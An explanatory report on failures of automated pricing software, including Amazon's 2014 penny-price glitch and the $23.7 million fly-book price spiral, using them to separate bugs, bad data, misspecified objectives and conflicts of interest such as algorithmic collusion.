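# Failures of automated pricing systems as evidence about misspecified objectives

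## Automated pricing and what it is told to aim at

Automated pricing is the use of software to set or change prices without a person approving each change. Airlines and hotels have used it for decades, and cheap tools now let a one-person shop on an online marketplace do the same. The software sometimes follows its instructions exactly and still sets a price nobody wanted, as when two booksellers' programs pushed the price of a single book to $23.7 million.

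Dynamic pricing and personalised pricing are easily confused with automated pricing. Dynamic pricing means changing a price over time as demand, supply or other conditions change. Durbin and D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools*, give the examples of an air fare that changes as departure approaches and an Uber fare that rises at rush hour. Personalised pricing means charging different people different prices based on data about them. Automated pricing may involve neither practice, and a manager could do either by hand. The operator of an automated pricing system is the firm or person on whose behalf it sets prices.

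### Four ways to instruct a pricing system

The simplest system is a repricer, a tool that changes a seller's price by a fixed rule, usually relative to rivals' prices. Amazon includes one free with its professional selling plan. A seller of phone chargers, for example, can match the lowest price on the site or set a price just below or above it. The seller must enter a minimum price and may enter a maximum, and the tool adjusts the price in near real time. Rules can also include conditions. Calzolari and Hanspach (2024), in *Pricing algorithms out of the box*, reproduce one that keeps a price five euros above the cheapest competitor as long as that price is at least cost plus five euros. Such a rule accounts for profit only by protecting a margin. The seller presumably expects a certain position relative to rivals to make money, but the rule doesn't include that expectation.

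Simple rules can produce a great variety of behaviour. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) built a simplified version of a commercial repricer for an experiment. It allowed whole-number prices from 2 to 10, one rule for when the seller had the winning offer, another for when it did not, and instructions for what to do at the limits. They counted 67,068 distinct strategies.

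With an optimiser built on a demand forecast, the operator chooses a quantity to maximise and the software works out the price. *Estimating profitable price bounds for prescriptive price optimization* (2025) describes this in two steps. The software estimates how sales of each item depend on prices, then searches between a lower and an upper bound for the prices that bring in the most revenue. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of such a system at the fashion retailer Zalando. For a pair of shoes in an end-of-season sale, the software forecasts how many pairs would sell at each possible discount and picks the discount with the best score. Zalando's staff oversee the system and choose between sets of recommended discounts, so it is a borderline case of automated pricing.

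Other systems learn by trial and error. The program sets a price, observes the result, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. This is called reinforcement learning. From July 2018, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried it for months on thousands of items at Tmall, a large Chinese shopping site. Their program could reprice an everyday household product once a day, using its recent prices, sales and visitor numbers and the state of similar products. Trial and error on live customers is costly. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, lists reliance on accurate simulators as one of the method's constraints, and Liu and colleagues had no market simulator. They first trained the program on records of prices that human specialists and older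 rules had set.

The newest systems take their instructions in prose. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told language models to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run". They gave the models the product's cost and a history of prices and sales, but no demand formula and no rule for responding to a rival. In a San Francisco boutique, an AI agent named Luna decides what to sell and what to charge, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Andon Labs, the firm behind Luna, told it to do whatever it wanted with the space and turn a profit. Limits can also be given in prose. When Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop, the instructions gave the vending machine's capacity and warned against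 orders "excessively larger" than that, leaving Claude to judge what was excessive.

Commercial products do not fit neatly into these categories. The repricing firm BQool, for instance, sells a learning tool that lets users choose among strategies ranging from maximum turnover to maximum profit per unit. Of the 185 tools that Calzolari and Hanspach catalogued, 55% were advertised as using AI and 27% as self-learning, but the two economists could not check these claims against the code.

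### How common it is

Firms guard their pricing methods closely, so all estimates of how many use automated pricing are partial. *This time it's personal* (Lombardelli and Patel, 2026) gives the most useful recent one. In a Bank of England survey of more than 1,600 British firms over the three months to January 2026, 21% used algorithms to adjust prices to data on demand, capacity or competitors, and firms expected the share to reach 31% within a year. The survey question did not distinguish between software that changes prices by itself and software whose suggestions a manager approves, so the share with fully automated pricing may well be lower. In a 2025 survey of over 2,200 business leaders by the consultancy Simon-Kucher, which Durbin and D'Innocenzio cite, 28% said they used AI for "real-time price optimization".

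Hiring data also support this. In a January 2026 Kansas City Fed bulletin, Adams, Liu and Miller found that the share of American pricing jobs that call for AI skills rose more than tenfold between 2010 and 2024, while pricing jobs as a share of all jobs fell by more than a third.

Most automated pricing software is fairly simple. Hillenbrand and colleagues, drawing on a 2023 study, describe fixed rules as vastly more prevalent in online retail than complex AI. AI agents that carry out pricing tasks themselves are rarer still. McKinsey's *The AI advantage in B2B pricing*, which covers sales between businesses, reports that adoption was generally under 10% in a November 2025 survey.

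### From a goal to a price

A firm's goal goes through several steps before it becomes the price a customer sees. Someone turns the goal into a target that a computer can measure, an algorithm optimizes for that target, and fixed limits catch some of the results before they become prices. Zalando's system shows how much can change along the way.

Zalando's managers wanted three things from a sales event: revenue, new and returning customers, and a profitable clearance of overstocked items. Revenue is easy to measure. The system prices articles and has no model of individual customers, so Birr and colleagues folded the second aim into the first and let revenue stand for both. For the third they used a figure they call long-term profit. It adds the profit from the sale to an estimate of what the leftover stock will earn afterwards, with every leftover unit of an article valued at the same average.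 The software then gives each article the discount *d* that maximises

LTP(*d*) + α · NMV(*d*)

where LTP is long-term profit and NMV, net merchandise value, is revenue after returns and sales tax. People choose α, which works as an exchange rate. At α = 0.2, the software will give up as much as 20 cents of long-term profit for one more euro of revenue now.

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure, and it leaves things out. Revenue is a proxy for customer loyalty in this formula, much as the number of homes bought could stand in for long-run profit at the property company Zillow. The formula has no term for the annoyance of a customer who paid full price a week before a deep discount. The model also treats each article separately, so it counts a discount on one shoe as a gain even if it merely takes sales from another. Birr and colleagues list such cross-effects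 as future work.

A flawed target can still work better than the one it replaces. Zalando's previous process for sales events aimed at an average level of discount and treated revenue and profit as secondary. Across 23 trials in twelve countries, the new system raised profit by about 6% (95% interval 0.8% to 11%) and made no significant difference to revenue. Nearly all of the researchers worked for Zalando. The new system also used better forecasts, so it is unclear how much of the 6% came from the new target.

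At Tmall, Liu and colleagues had to change their pricing program's reward twice. They started with revenue, but it rose and fell with the number of visitors, whatever the price. Revenue per visitor worked for luxuries, where it moved against price (a correlation of −0.57), but for everyday goods the correlation was only 0.15 and the program did not reliably settle on a policy. They finally rewarded the change in revenue per visitor since an earlier date, and report that this worked better than revenue. But this reward is further from what a shopkeeper cares about, because a product selling steadily at an excellent price earns zero.

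Finally, guardrails are fixed limits that the system may not cross, such as a lowest or highest price. Amazon's compulsory minimum is one example. The Tmall program had to keep each product's price between its lowest and highest prices over a set past period, and Zalando's regular system keeps discounts between 0% and 70%. Such limits stop absurd prices but do much less to prevent a price that is somewhat wrong every day and always within bounds.

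In this report, a system's *objective* is the quantity or rule its builders have it pursue, including any constraints. Objective misspecification is a gap between the written objective and what the operator, or another named party, wants, such that pursuing the objective well still causes harm. A program that pursues a sensible target badly has a different fault. The definition requires a named party because buyers and sellers want different prices.

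### Two sellers, worked through

Take two sellers of similar products, with no costs. If the first charges p₁ and the second p₂, the first sells

q₁ = 12 − 2p₁ + p₂

and the second sells the mirror image, 12 − 2p₂ + p₁. When a seller raises its price by 1 it loses two sales, and one of them goes to the rival.

Suppose each seller looks after itself. The first earns p₁ × (12 − 2p₁ + p₂). With p₂ held fixed, that profit is highest where its slope, 12 − 4p₁ + p₂, equals zero, which gives a best reply of

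p₁ = 3 + p₂/4

The second seller's best reply has the same form. Both sellers give their best reply only when p = 3 + p/4, so p = 4. Each then sells 12 − 8 + 4 = 8 units and earns 32. A seller who moves alone earns only 30, whether it sells 6 units at a price of 5 or 10 units at a price of 3. The competitive price is therefore 4, since no seller gains by changing its own price alone. Economists call this the one-shot Nash equilibrium. The competitive price can be well above cost, as it is here, because some buyers prefer one product to the other and will pay a little more for it.

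If one owner buys both firms and charges the same price p for each product, each product sells 12 − 2p + p = 12 − p units and earns p × (12 − p), which peaks at p = 6. At that price, sales of each product fall to 6 units and the profit on each rises to 36. The price of 6 is the joint-profit price, the one that a single owner of all the competing firms would choose. Any price above the competitive one, which is 4 in this market, is supracompetitive.

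Two separate sellers would both prefer a price of 6 to a price of 4, but each can gain by undercutting the other. Against a rival at 6, the best reply is 3 + 6/4 = 4.5. The undercutter sells 12 − 9 + 6 = 9 units and earns 40.5. The rival, still at 6, sells 12 − 12 + 4.5 = 4.5 units and earns 27. If the rival then makes its own best reply, it drops to about 4.13, the first seller answers with about 4.03, and both prices fall back towards 4. High prices last only if something makes undercutting unattractive, such as the expectation that the rival will retaliate for long enough to wipe out the gain.

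The same market can show the effect of a bad proxy. The first seller's manager might want profit but set the software to maximise units sold, thinking that sales lead to profit. If the rival charges 4, the software cuts the price to zero, sells 16 units, twice as many as before, and earns nothing. With a minimum price of 3, it sells 10 units and earns 30, which is 2 less than it could have earned. The minimum price makes the loss much smaller, but also easier to miss.

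Suppose instead that both managers set long-run profit as the objective and both programs settle on a price of 6. The sellers get what they wanted, but buyers get 12 units instead of 16 and pay 50% more for each. The objective can therefore be called misspecified only from the buyers' point of view.

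## Wrong objectives told apart from bugs, bad forecasts and intended harm

Pricing software can harm a seller by giving away the seller's goods, or a buyer by charging 6 when competition would have brought the price to 4. The software's objective may be at fault in either case, but broken code and bad data also produce harmful prices. Four questions, asked in order, distinguish the possible causes.

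1. Did the system carry out its objective as written? If not, the failure is a bug.
2. Would correct beliefs about the world have removed the harm? If so, it is a forecasting error.
3. If neither explains the harm, would the operator disown the result? If so, the objective was misspecified for the operator.
4. If the operator would accept the result, would other people object? If so, there is a conflict of interest, and the objective is "misspecified" only relative to those people, usually the buying public.

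The order matters because a failure is not evidence about an objective that the software never carried out. If broken code sets a price of 1p, it is impossible to tell from the price whether the seller's instructions were bad. They may have been, so the later questions are worth asking again once someone has repaired the code.

### Easy cases and borderline ones

Informed Repricer, a tool for Amazon sellers, had a clear bug in April 2018. Its engineers made a small change to speed up the program, which left the field identifying the user blank. The tool could no longer detect when that user already held the Buy Box, the offer behind Amazon's main purchase button, so it kept cutting the price to win it. About 200 users were affected, according to the vendor's post-mortem, which is reproduced in Pingoru's *Pricing errors for listings that have the Buy Box* (2018).

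An undated episode on Amazon's British site was, loosely, a forecasting error, though the false information concerned current postage charges rather than future ones. Sellers in the forum thread *Amazon price bug my fba items selling for 70% cheaper* concluded that Amazon's data feed had begun to show postage of £4.49 or £2.99 on goods that carried no such charge, and that repricers had taken the same sum off the price of the goods. One seller in a related thread, *Fba items having postage charges added to price*, reported more than 300 sales, with £6 items selling for 67p. The tools followed their rules, and correct postage figures would have prevented the losses. Pingoru's *Incident involving incorrect shipping prices* (2017) records an earlier fault of the same kind in Amazon's shipping reports, which makes the sellers' diagnosis plausible.

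Informed's program also acted on false information, in this case that its user had not won the Buy Box. But the tool's own code produced that error, whereas the false postage came from outside. Whether such an error counts as a bug therefore depends on where one draws the system's boundary. For Amazon, the postage charge was presumably a bug.

The question about beliefs covers only the factual assumptions the software uses. If it also covered the operator's beliefs, nearly every bad objective would count as a forecasting error, since an operator who foresaw the outcome would have written different instructions.

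Repricer.com's guide *Why Your Amazon Repricing Keeps Lowering Your Price to the Bottom* (last checked by the company in August 2026) describes an objective misspecified for the operator. A seller sets a minimum price of $14.00 because it feels safe, but the break-even price is $15.50. The software undercuts rivals until it reaches $14.00 and loses $1.50 on each sale at that price, while the dashboard shows an excellent share of Buy Box wins. "It is doing exactly what you told it to do", the guide explains. The vendor has an interest in blaming the customer's settings rather than its tool, but the arithmetic supports its diagnosis here. If the tool had calculated the minimum from recorded costs and one of them was out of date, the same loss would count as a forecasting error.

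Rivals can also exploit a bad rule. A reader's comment on the trade news site ChannelX (2014) describes a radio caller who sold about 1,000 products without repricing software and deliberately set low prices. Other sellers' repricing software followed the prices down, those sellers sold out at thin margins, and the caller then raised prices again. This is hearsay, but the trick would work against any rule that follows the cheapest offer regardless of why it is cheap. Better price data would not help, because the rival's low price is real.

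The price-fixing case in EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Seller Pleads Guilty to Price Fixing* (2016) is a conflict of interest between a cartel and its customers. A British seller admitted to the UK's competition authority that it had used automated repricing software to run an illegal cartel, and agreed to accept a fine. The software did what the cartel's members wanted, which was to keep them from competing on price at their customers' expense.

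### Misspecified for whom

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, make the same distinction for AI systems generally. Direct alignment means a system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of any harm to others. Social alignment means its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone the system affects.

Korinek and Balwit give an example in which the type of failure depends on the operator's reaction. Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, and political polarisation rises sharply. If Mark finds out and does not change course, they class it as a failure of social alignment. If he is dismayed, the same software illustrates how hard it is to choose the right goal, a problem of direct alignment. Operators can easily claim dismay once journalists ask about the harm, so a better sign is whether they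 change the objective after learning what it does, especially if the change costs money.

There is a decent case that the objective is misspecified in both versions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) treats a reward function as misspecified when it differs from what the relevant humans value, and counts "others affected by the agent's behavior" among those humans. Both versions also go wrong in the same way, because the formula has no term for something that matters, whether the seller's profit or buyers' losses. Competition law strengthens the case because it prohibits sellers from fixing prices, and an instruction to maximise profit leaves out that limit, which binds the operator regardless of what the operator wants.

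Most of the AI safety literature uses narrower terms. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 survey by Amodei and colleagues, lists "the wrong objective function" among the causes of accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) quotes the survey's definition of an accident, which requires that a designer had some objective in mind and that the system "produced harmful and unexpected results". The cartel's high prices were harmful but expected, so they don't meet this definition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also limits misalignment to harm that arises despite good human intentions, and classifies deliberate harm as misuse.

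When two programs both arrive at a price of 6 and neither manager planned it, though, the harm is better described as a structural risk than as misuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses that category for harm that comes from the interaction of several agents, with no single one at fault. The paper counts an action as misalignment only if the AI system knows that its developer did not intend it. A repricer does not know what its developer intended, so under that definition even the $14.00 floor would count as a mistake rather than misalignment.

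The wider use also has a practical weakness. Buyers would always like to pay less, so if their displeasure were enough to show that an objective was misspecified, every price above zero would show it. Anyone making the claim therefore needs a benchmark, such as the competitive price or cartel law. Korinek and Balwit face the same problem for society as a whole. They think a full account of society's preferences is unattainable, and look to laws, norms and markets for a partial one.

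The distinction affects whether a seller will want to fix the problem. A seller losing $1.50 a sale will correct the minimum price once somebody points it out. Two sellers earning 36 each instead of 32 have no such motive, and stating their goals more clearly would only help them achieve those goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many techniques for aligning advanced AI with people's goals plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. Similarly, though at much lower stakes, a repricer that follows instructions more faithfully is also more reliable for a cartel to use. It is therefore better to write "misspecified for the seller" or "misspecified relative to the public" than just "misspecified", because the single word doesn't show whether the operator would welcome a correction.

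### The penny sales of 12 December 2014

RepricerExpress, a Derry firm now trading as Repricer.com, sold software that kept Amazon sellers' prices competitive. Sellers could set minimum and maximum prices, according to The Irish Times' *Derry firm apologises for role in accidental Amazon price cut*. Between 7 and 8 pm on Friday 12 December 2014, the prices of thousands of items on Amazon UK crashed, many to 1p. One customer ordered 59 mobile phones at a penny each. Another bought 95 board games at 99p instead of £12.99, The Guardian's *Amazon sellers hit by nightmare before Christmas* reported.

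Martin Le Corre, who sold toys and games, had 1,600 orders by the end of the hour and valued the stock involved at £50,000 to £100,000. Judith Blackford's fancy dress business sold 675 items, and she expected to lose £15,000 to £20,000. Mehboob Rasool, who sold furniture and electrical goods, told City AM (*Amazon glitch sparks outrage as thousands of products sold for 1p*) that 12,000 products had been sold and that Amazon had charged about £4,800 in fees. These are the sellers' own early figures, and some include orders that Amazon may later have cancelled.

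A seller's loss depended largely on where its stock was. Sellers who packed their own orders could cancel them, but those who used Fulfilment by Amazon had their goods stored and sent out automatically by Amazon. The video game retailer Go2Games did both. It stopped the orders from its own warehouse, but Amazon shipped £10,990.78 of its goods, for which customers had paid £146.59, according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014). In City AM's *Small businesses make plea to Amazon customers over 1p glitch*, the firm's director estimated that the glitch had affected £358,000 of stock, so only about 3% of the affected stock was shipped.

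Delivery speed also affected which orders Amazon shipped. Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* passed on reports that priority and two-day orders had shipped while Amazon cancelled many others. In a Guardian article reprinted by Manchester Digital, sellers said penny orders were still leaving Amazon's warehouses on Monday afternoon.

Amazon said it had cancelled "the vast majority" of the orders and would charge no fees on those. It refused to reimburse sellers for the rest and referred them to the software company, according to South China Morning Post's *Amazon refuses to compensate retailers over 1p price glitch*. RepricerExpress apologised but had offered no compensation by Monday. Its chief executive, Brendan Doherty, said in a statement for EcommerceBytes's *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch* that new prices were correct within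 about an hour of the first report and that restoring the old ones took a few more hours. He did not give a cause in the statement.

Journalists offered several explanations for the pricing error on Amazon. Fortune described a "self-reinforcing loop" in which the software repriced goods down to a penny. Van Looveren (2014), in *Software error sparked exceptional Amazon sales*, wrote that the program took its lowest-price guideline "a bit too seriously", which sounds like a bad objective but doesn't explain the mechanism. Practical Ecommerce noted that the software should never have gone below a seller's minimum price, but "somehow, this safeguard was ignored".

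### Why the verdict turns on the price floor

A seller who wants to beat the cheapest rival by a penny, but never to charge less than a minimum *m*, has in effect written one rule:

*p* = max(*m*, *r* − £0.01)

Here *p* is the seller's price, *r* is the rival's price and *m* is the price floor. With *m* at £10, the seller charges £12.98 when the rival charges £12.99, and £10 when the rival charges 2p. Without *m*, the seller charges 1p when the rival charges 2p. The floor is as much a part of the objective as the undercutting, and it is the only part that reflects what the goods cost.

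If the sellers had set sensible minimum prices and the software sent Amazon a price of 1p anyway, it did not carry out its objective, so the failure was a bug. This holds even if Fortune was right about the loop, because a working minimum would have stopped the loop there. But if the sellers had left the minimum blank or set it at a penny, a loop could have reached 1p by following the rule exactly, with accurate data on rivals' prices. In that case the objective would have been misspecified for the operator, since every seller disowned the result.

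The bug is a much more likely explanation than an undercutting loop. At a hundred one-penny cuts an hour, a £12.99 game would take about 13 hours to reach 1p. Larger cuts would be faster, but they would not explain why so many unrelated sellers' prices collapsed in the same hour, whereas a fault in their shared software would. RepricerExpress also told customers by email that the issue was with its software, and it corrected new prices centrally, without waiting for sellers to rewrite their rules. An undercutting loop may still have driven prices down once the price floors stopped working.

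Some sellers may have had no second safeguard when the price floor in RepricerExpress failed. Amazon had its own checks for suspicious prices, but sellers could opt out of all of them at once. In the statement that ChannelX printed, Doherty urged sellers not to switch off Amazon's pricing alerts, which suggests that some had.

In the week before the failure, Amazon had announced that it would end the blanket opt-out on 14 January 2015. Sellers could then set a minimum and maximum price for each product, and Amazon would apply default limits to products without them. It based those limits on past prices, according to RepricerExpress' *Additional Safety Measures to Avoid Amazon Pricing Errors*, and would take down listings that appeared to break them.

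A missing price floor is evidence about objectives because it means someone left out a limit the operator cared about. The reasons are often ordinary. Another reader at ChannelX, for example, complained that setting minimums on thousands of listings would take weeks. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that nobody can write a reward function covering every situation an AI system might meet. A floor makes up for some of that incompleteness with little effort, since the seller only needs to know what the goods cost and doesn't have to foresee pricing loops or rivals' baiting.

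A failed price floor is evidence about engineering. RepricerExpress handled both the undercutting and the floor, so one fault could disable both. In 2018 the code above Informed's floor was broken, but its users' prices still stopped at the floor. Informed then added another check that ran just before each price went to the marketplace.

A price floor can also work as designed and still give no protection if it relies on the same bad data as the price. That seems to have happened with the false postage charges, which the repricers apparently counted towards the minimum. One seller responded by adding £4.49 to every minimum price. This made many of the goods far too expensive, but the seller thought that was better than selling at a loss.

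## Pricing rules that react to each other: the 23.7 million dollar book

In April 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's 1992 book on how fruit flies develop. The book was out of print. Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91 plus $3.99 shipping. Eisen kept watching the page and described what happened in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

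A seller called profnath was asking the $1.73 million, and another called bordeebook was asking $2,198,177.95, according to Wired's *How A Book About Flies Came To Be Priced $24 Million* (2011). When Eisen reloaded the page, both prices were close to $2.8 million, and by the end of that day bordeebook's had reached $3,536,675.57. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. This went on until 18 April, when bordeebook's price reached $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon dropped to $134.97, which is 1.27059 times as much.

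Eisen had to guess the purpose of each rule. He thought profnath's was easy to explain, since the seller presumably had a copy and wanted to charge slightly less than anyone else, as with $9.98 against $10.00. It is harder to see why a seller would want to charge 27% more than a rival on the same page. Eisen considered that bordeebook, which had far more positive feedback than most sellers, might be charging for its reputation, but he thought that a risky way to sell a book. He preferred the explanation that bordeebook did not own the book. If a customer ordered one, it would buy profnath's copy and send that on, so its price had to cover the purchase and leave a profit. A reader's comment under Anderson (2011), *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, makes this more believable by pointing out that bookshops had for decades used catalogues to sell stock they didn't hold.

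### The arithmetic of the spiral

Call one move by each seller a round. Over a round, bordeebook's price is multiplied by

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

so it rises by almost 27%, and it doubles about every 2.9 rounds (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.2684). Ten rounds multiply it by 10.78, which takes $2,198,177.95 to within $50 of the peak. Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April, according to the CNN report quoted in January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), and ten days fits one round a day.

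Nobody recorded how the spiral began. If it started at about $134.97, the price the sellers later returned to, it needed about 51 rounds to reach the peak. At one round a day, that puts the start in late February, seven weeks before anyone stepped in. The estimate assumes that both multipliers stayed the same and that neither seller missed a day. It depends much less on the starting price, because at this growth rate a few more rounds make up for a much lower start. Starting at $35.54, the price of the cheapest used copy, gives 56 rounds, and starting at $1,000 gives 42.

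The reset may not have ended the price increases. On 23 April Anderson found that the price had risen from $134.97 to $237.19. The old multipliers would have raised it to $171, then $217, then $275, without reaching $237.19 at any step, so at least one seller had probably changed something.

### Each rule on its own

If bordeebook had kept its price at $100, profnath's rule would have set a price of $99.83 and stopped. If profnath had stayed at $100, bordeebook's rule would have set a price of $127.06, enough to buy the book, ship it and make a profit. Each rule is reasonable against a rival who sets prices independently, but no pair of positive prices satisfies both, because bordeebook's price can't be 27% above profnath's while profnath's is only 0.17% below bordeebook's.

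The fault therefore lay in how the two rules interacted. A seller who tested its rule on a month of the rival's past prices would have found nothing wrong, because past prices do not change in response. To predict the spiral, a seller also needed to know the other's multiplier. Eisen could work out both multipliers from the public page. He writes that he and the people he talked to began thinking of ways to exploit sellers whose prices they could predict to five significant digits.

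Both programs apparently followed their instructions on accurate data, whereas in the RepricerExpress penny sales, prices collapsed most likely because the software the sellers shared broke. A fixed multiplier hardly optimises anything, but the instruction still left out something the operator cared about, and profnath's abrupt price cut suggests that its operator did not want the result. Either seller could have fixed the omission by setting a maximum price. If profnath had entered a maximum of $200, bordeebook would have stopped at $254.12, and neither seller would have needed to know the other's rule. Amazon's free repricer requires a minimum price, which protects sellers from charging far too little but not from charging more than buyers will pay.

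The damage was also small. Nobody is likely to have paid $23.7 million, so the sellers lost only what they might have earned by selling an out-of-print textbook at a normal price. But the error was harder to notice than the penny sales, which brought a flood of orders. A price that is far too high brings no orders, which for a slow-selling book is hard to tell from an ordinary week.

### When a loop explodes and when it settles

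A feedback loop is a process in which a system's output changes its own later input. Here the loop ran through a competitor. Suppose one seller charges *a* times the rival's price, and the rival answers with *b* times that plus a fixed addition *c*, which is zero or more. If the rival's price is *r* now, after one round it is

*r*′ = *ab* · *r* + *c*

A resting price is one that this rule leaves unchanged. Setting *r*′ equal to *r* gives

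*r*\* = *c* / (1 − *ab*)

Each round multiplies the price's distance from *r*\* by *ab*, so the price settles at *r*\* if *ab* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *ab* is above 1. If *ab* is exactly 1, the price rises by *c* every round, or stays where it started if *c* is zero.

Some real pricing rules add a fixed amount. The rule reproduced by Calzolari and Hanspach sets the price five euros above the cheapest competitor, so *b* = 1 and *c* = 5. If bordeebook had added a flat $28.74, the gap between the two prices after the reset, instead of 27%, *ab* would have been 0.9983 and the loop would have been stable. After 51 rounds bordeebook's price would have been about $1,500 instead of $23.7 million, but it would still have been rising toward a resting price of 28.74 ÷ 0.0017, or about $16,900. Stability guarantees only that the price eventually settles, and it settles at a sensible figure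 only if the undercutting is substantial. If profnath had cut by 20%, bordeebook would have settled at $143.70.

If both sellers undercut each other, the price falls. When each goes 1% below the other, *ab* = 0.9801 and *c* = 0, so the resting price is zero and the price halves about every 34 rounds. That takes about a month at one round a day, but less than six hours at ten minutes a round. The repricers in Calzolari and Hanspach's survey typically claim to react within a few minutes. Using hourly data on five major online retailers, Brown and MacKay (2021), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, found that each changed prices at regular intervals, that these intervals differed between retailers, and that the faster retailers appeared to use rules based on rivals' prices.

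Price floors stop the fall in prices, and the higher floor determines where it stops. If one seller will not go below $12 and the other will not go below $9, the first stops at $12. The second then charges $11.88 and takes the sales without reaching its own floor. Buyers benefit from the lower prices. Sellers can base a floor on their costs, but they have no equally obvious basis for a ceiling.

### Adding a third seller

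Whether more than two sellers would produce even more bizarre results, as Eisen expected, depends on which prices the rules track. Suppose the two booksellers' programs had tracked the cheapest other new copy, and a third seller had offered one at a fixed $150. Once bordeebook's price passed $150, profnath would have undercut the third seller instead, at $149.75, and bordeebook would have stopped at $190.26. If the third seller had undercut the cheapest other copy by 1%, that seller and profnath would have pushed each other's prices down by about 1.2% a round, with bordeebook following at 27% above the lowest price.

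When every seller sets its price by applying a multiplier to the cheapest rival's price, prices rise without limit only if the product of the two smallest multipliers is above 1, because the sellers using those two end up reacting to each other. One ordinary undercutter, such as profnath, is not enough to stop a spiral, but two are. Runaway increases should therefore occur mostly in markets with few sellers, such as the market for new copies of an old textbook.

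Rules aimed at a named rival lose this protection. If profnath follows bordeebook, bordeebook follows a third seller and the third seller follows profnath, each full round multiplies the price by the product of all three multipliers. With two cuts of 0.17% and one markup of 27%, that product is 1.266, so the price rises almost as fast as before, regardless of what sellers outside the ring charge. Half of the 185 repricing tools that Calzolari and Hanspach examined could target or exclude particular competitors.

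### How common repricers were on Amazon

Chen, Mislove and Wilson made the first large count of such rules in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (2016). They recorded sellers' prices for 1,641 best-selling products every 25 minutes, over twelve weeks in late 2014 and six weeks in the summer of 2015. They could not see the sellers' software, so they used price changes to identify sellers who were likely using pricing programs. They counted a seller if its price for a product changed at least 20 times and closely tracked (with a rank correlation of 0.7 or more) the lowest price, the second-lowest price or Amazon's own.

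By that test, 543 sellers used algorithmic pricing, on 513 of the products. They made up 2.4% of all sellers but 38% of those who had changed any product's price 20 times or more. The count depends a good deal on the threshold, and rises to 918 sellers with a threshold of ten changes. The method also misses software that sets prices without following a rival.

Most of these sellers stayed close to their target price, as profnath did, with 70% of those who tracked the lowest price staying within $1 of it. Markups like bordeebook's also appeared. A number of sellers priced 15% to 30% above Amazon, which Chen and colleagues suggest may reflect the commission of around 15% that Amazon charges other sellers. On one product, Amazon itself kept a small premium over the cheapest rival. Both of the pricing rules behind the book's price spiral were thus in ordinary use, yet Chen and colleagues saw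 no runaway prices in their data. This is somewhat reassuring about popular goods but is little evidence about obscure ones, because best-sellers have many more sellers than a random Amazon product, and having many sellers who undercut each other prevents a spiral.

### Undercutting and then resetting

The common danger for Amazon sellers is a downward price loop, and repricing companies have developed a remedy for it. Their software undercuts the cheapest rival until the price reaches the seller's minimum, then jumps to the seller's maximum and starts again. The jump works only if the rival's program follows the price up, which a simple undercutting rule does because it always sets a price just below the competition. Profnath's program followed bordeebook's into the millions in this way. The repricing software makes many cuts between jumps, but profnath made only one cut for each of bordeebook's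 markups. Cancelling one 27% markup would take about 141 cuts of 0.17%.

In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff examined the menus of popular repricers and found that all of them offered undercutting and most offered resets. Informed, for example, had a "Smart Price Reset" that raised the price to the maximum at the time of day with the fewest past sales. SellerSnap had a "Yo-Yo" rule that, in the configuration Musolff reproduces, raised the price to the maximum for 20 minutes in every 180.

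Musolff then used a repricing company's records to follow prices before and after sellers switched these tools on. The analysis of ordinary repricing covers 27,314 offers, each being one seller's listing of one product. On the day of activation, the seller's own price fell by about 7%, while the Buy Box price did not move. The seller's share of time in the Buy Box rose by almost six percentage points, from 26%. At first, the rule worked as intended, taking sales from rivals who had not changed their prices. Then the market price began to fall too, and Musolff's main estimates put the eventual drop at 16.93% for the seller's own price and 9.67% for the market price. Sellers chose when to activate the software, which could bias the comparison, but their prices had been roughly flat in the preceding two weeks.

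Resets raised prices gradually. The Buy Box price did not change on the day a seller activated a resetting rule, but it was about 3% higher after 30 days and about 8% higher after 90. On products with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices and competitors' prices both eventually rose by 11.4%. In more crowded markets, the effect on the market price was weaker and less clear. One possible reason, based on Musolff's model, is that several undercutters keep tracking one another when another seller raises its price, so none of them follows the reset.

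The model also predicts that when one seller undercuts and the other resets, the average price over the cycle is the price that would maximize their joint profit. If that price is $10, the cycle might slide from $15 to $5 and jump back, so buyers pay more than a monopolist would charge about half the time. Such cycles were fairly rare in Musolff's data, even among products where at least one seller used a repricer. However, the definition was strict, requiring a cycle to have at least seven downward steps and belong to a run of four cycles.

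### Rules that match, and rules that follow upwards

Musolff points out that a rule that matches the rival's price leaves no visible pattern. Two matching rules have *ab* = 1 and *c* = 0, so the price stays where it starts. A high price that never moves looks much like a competitive one to anyone who cannot see costs.

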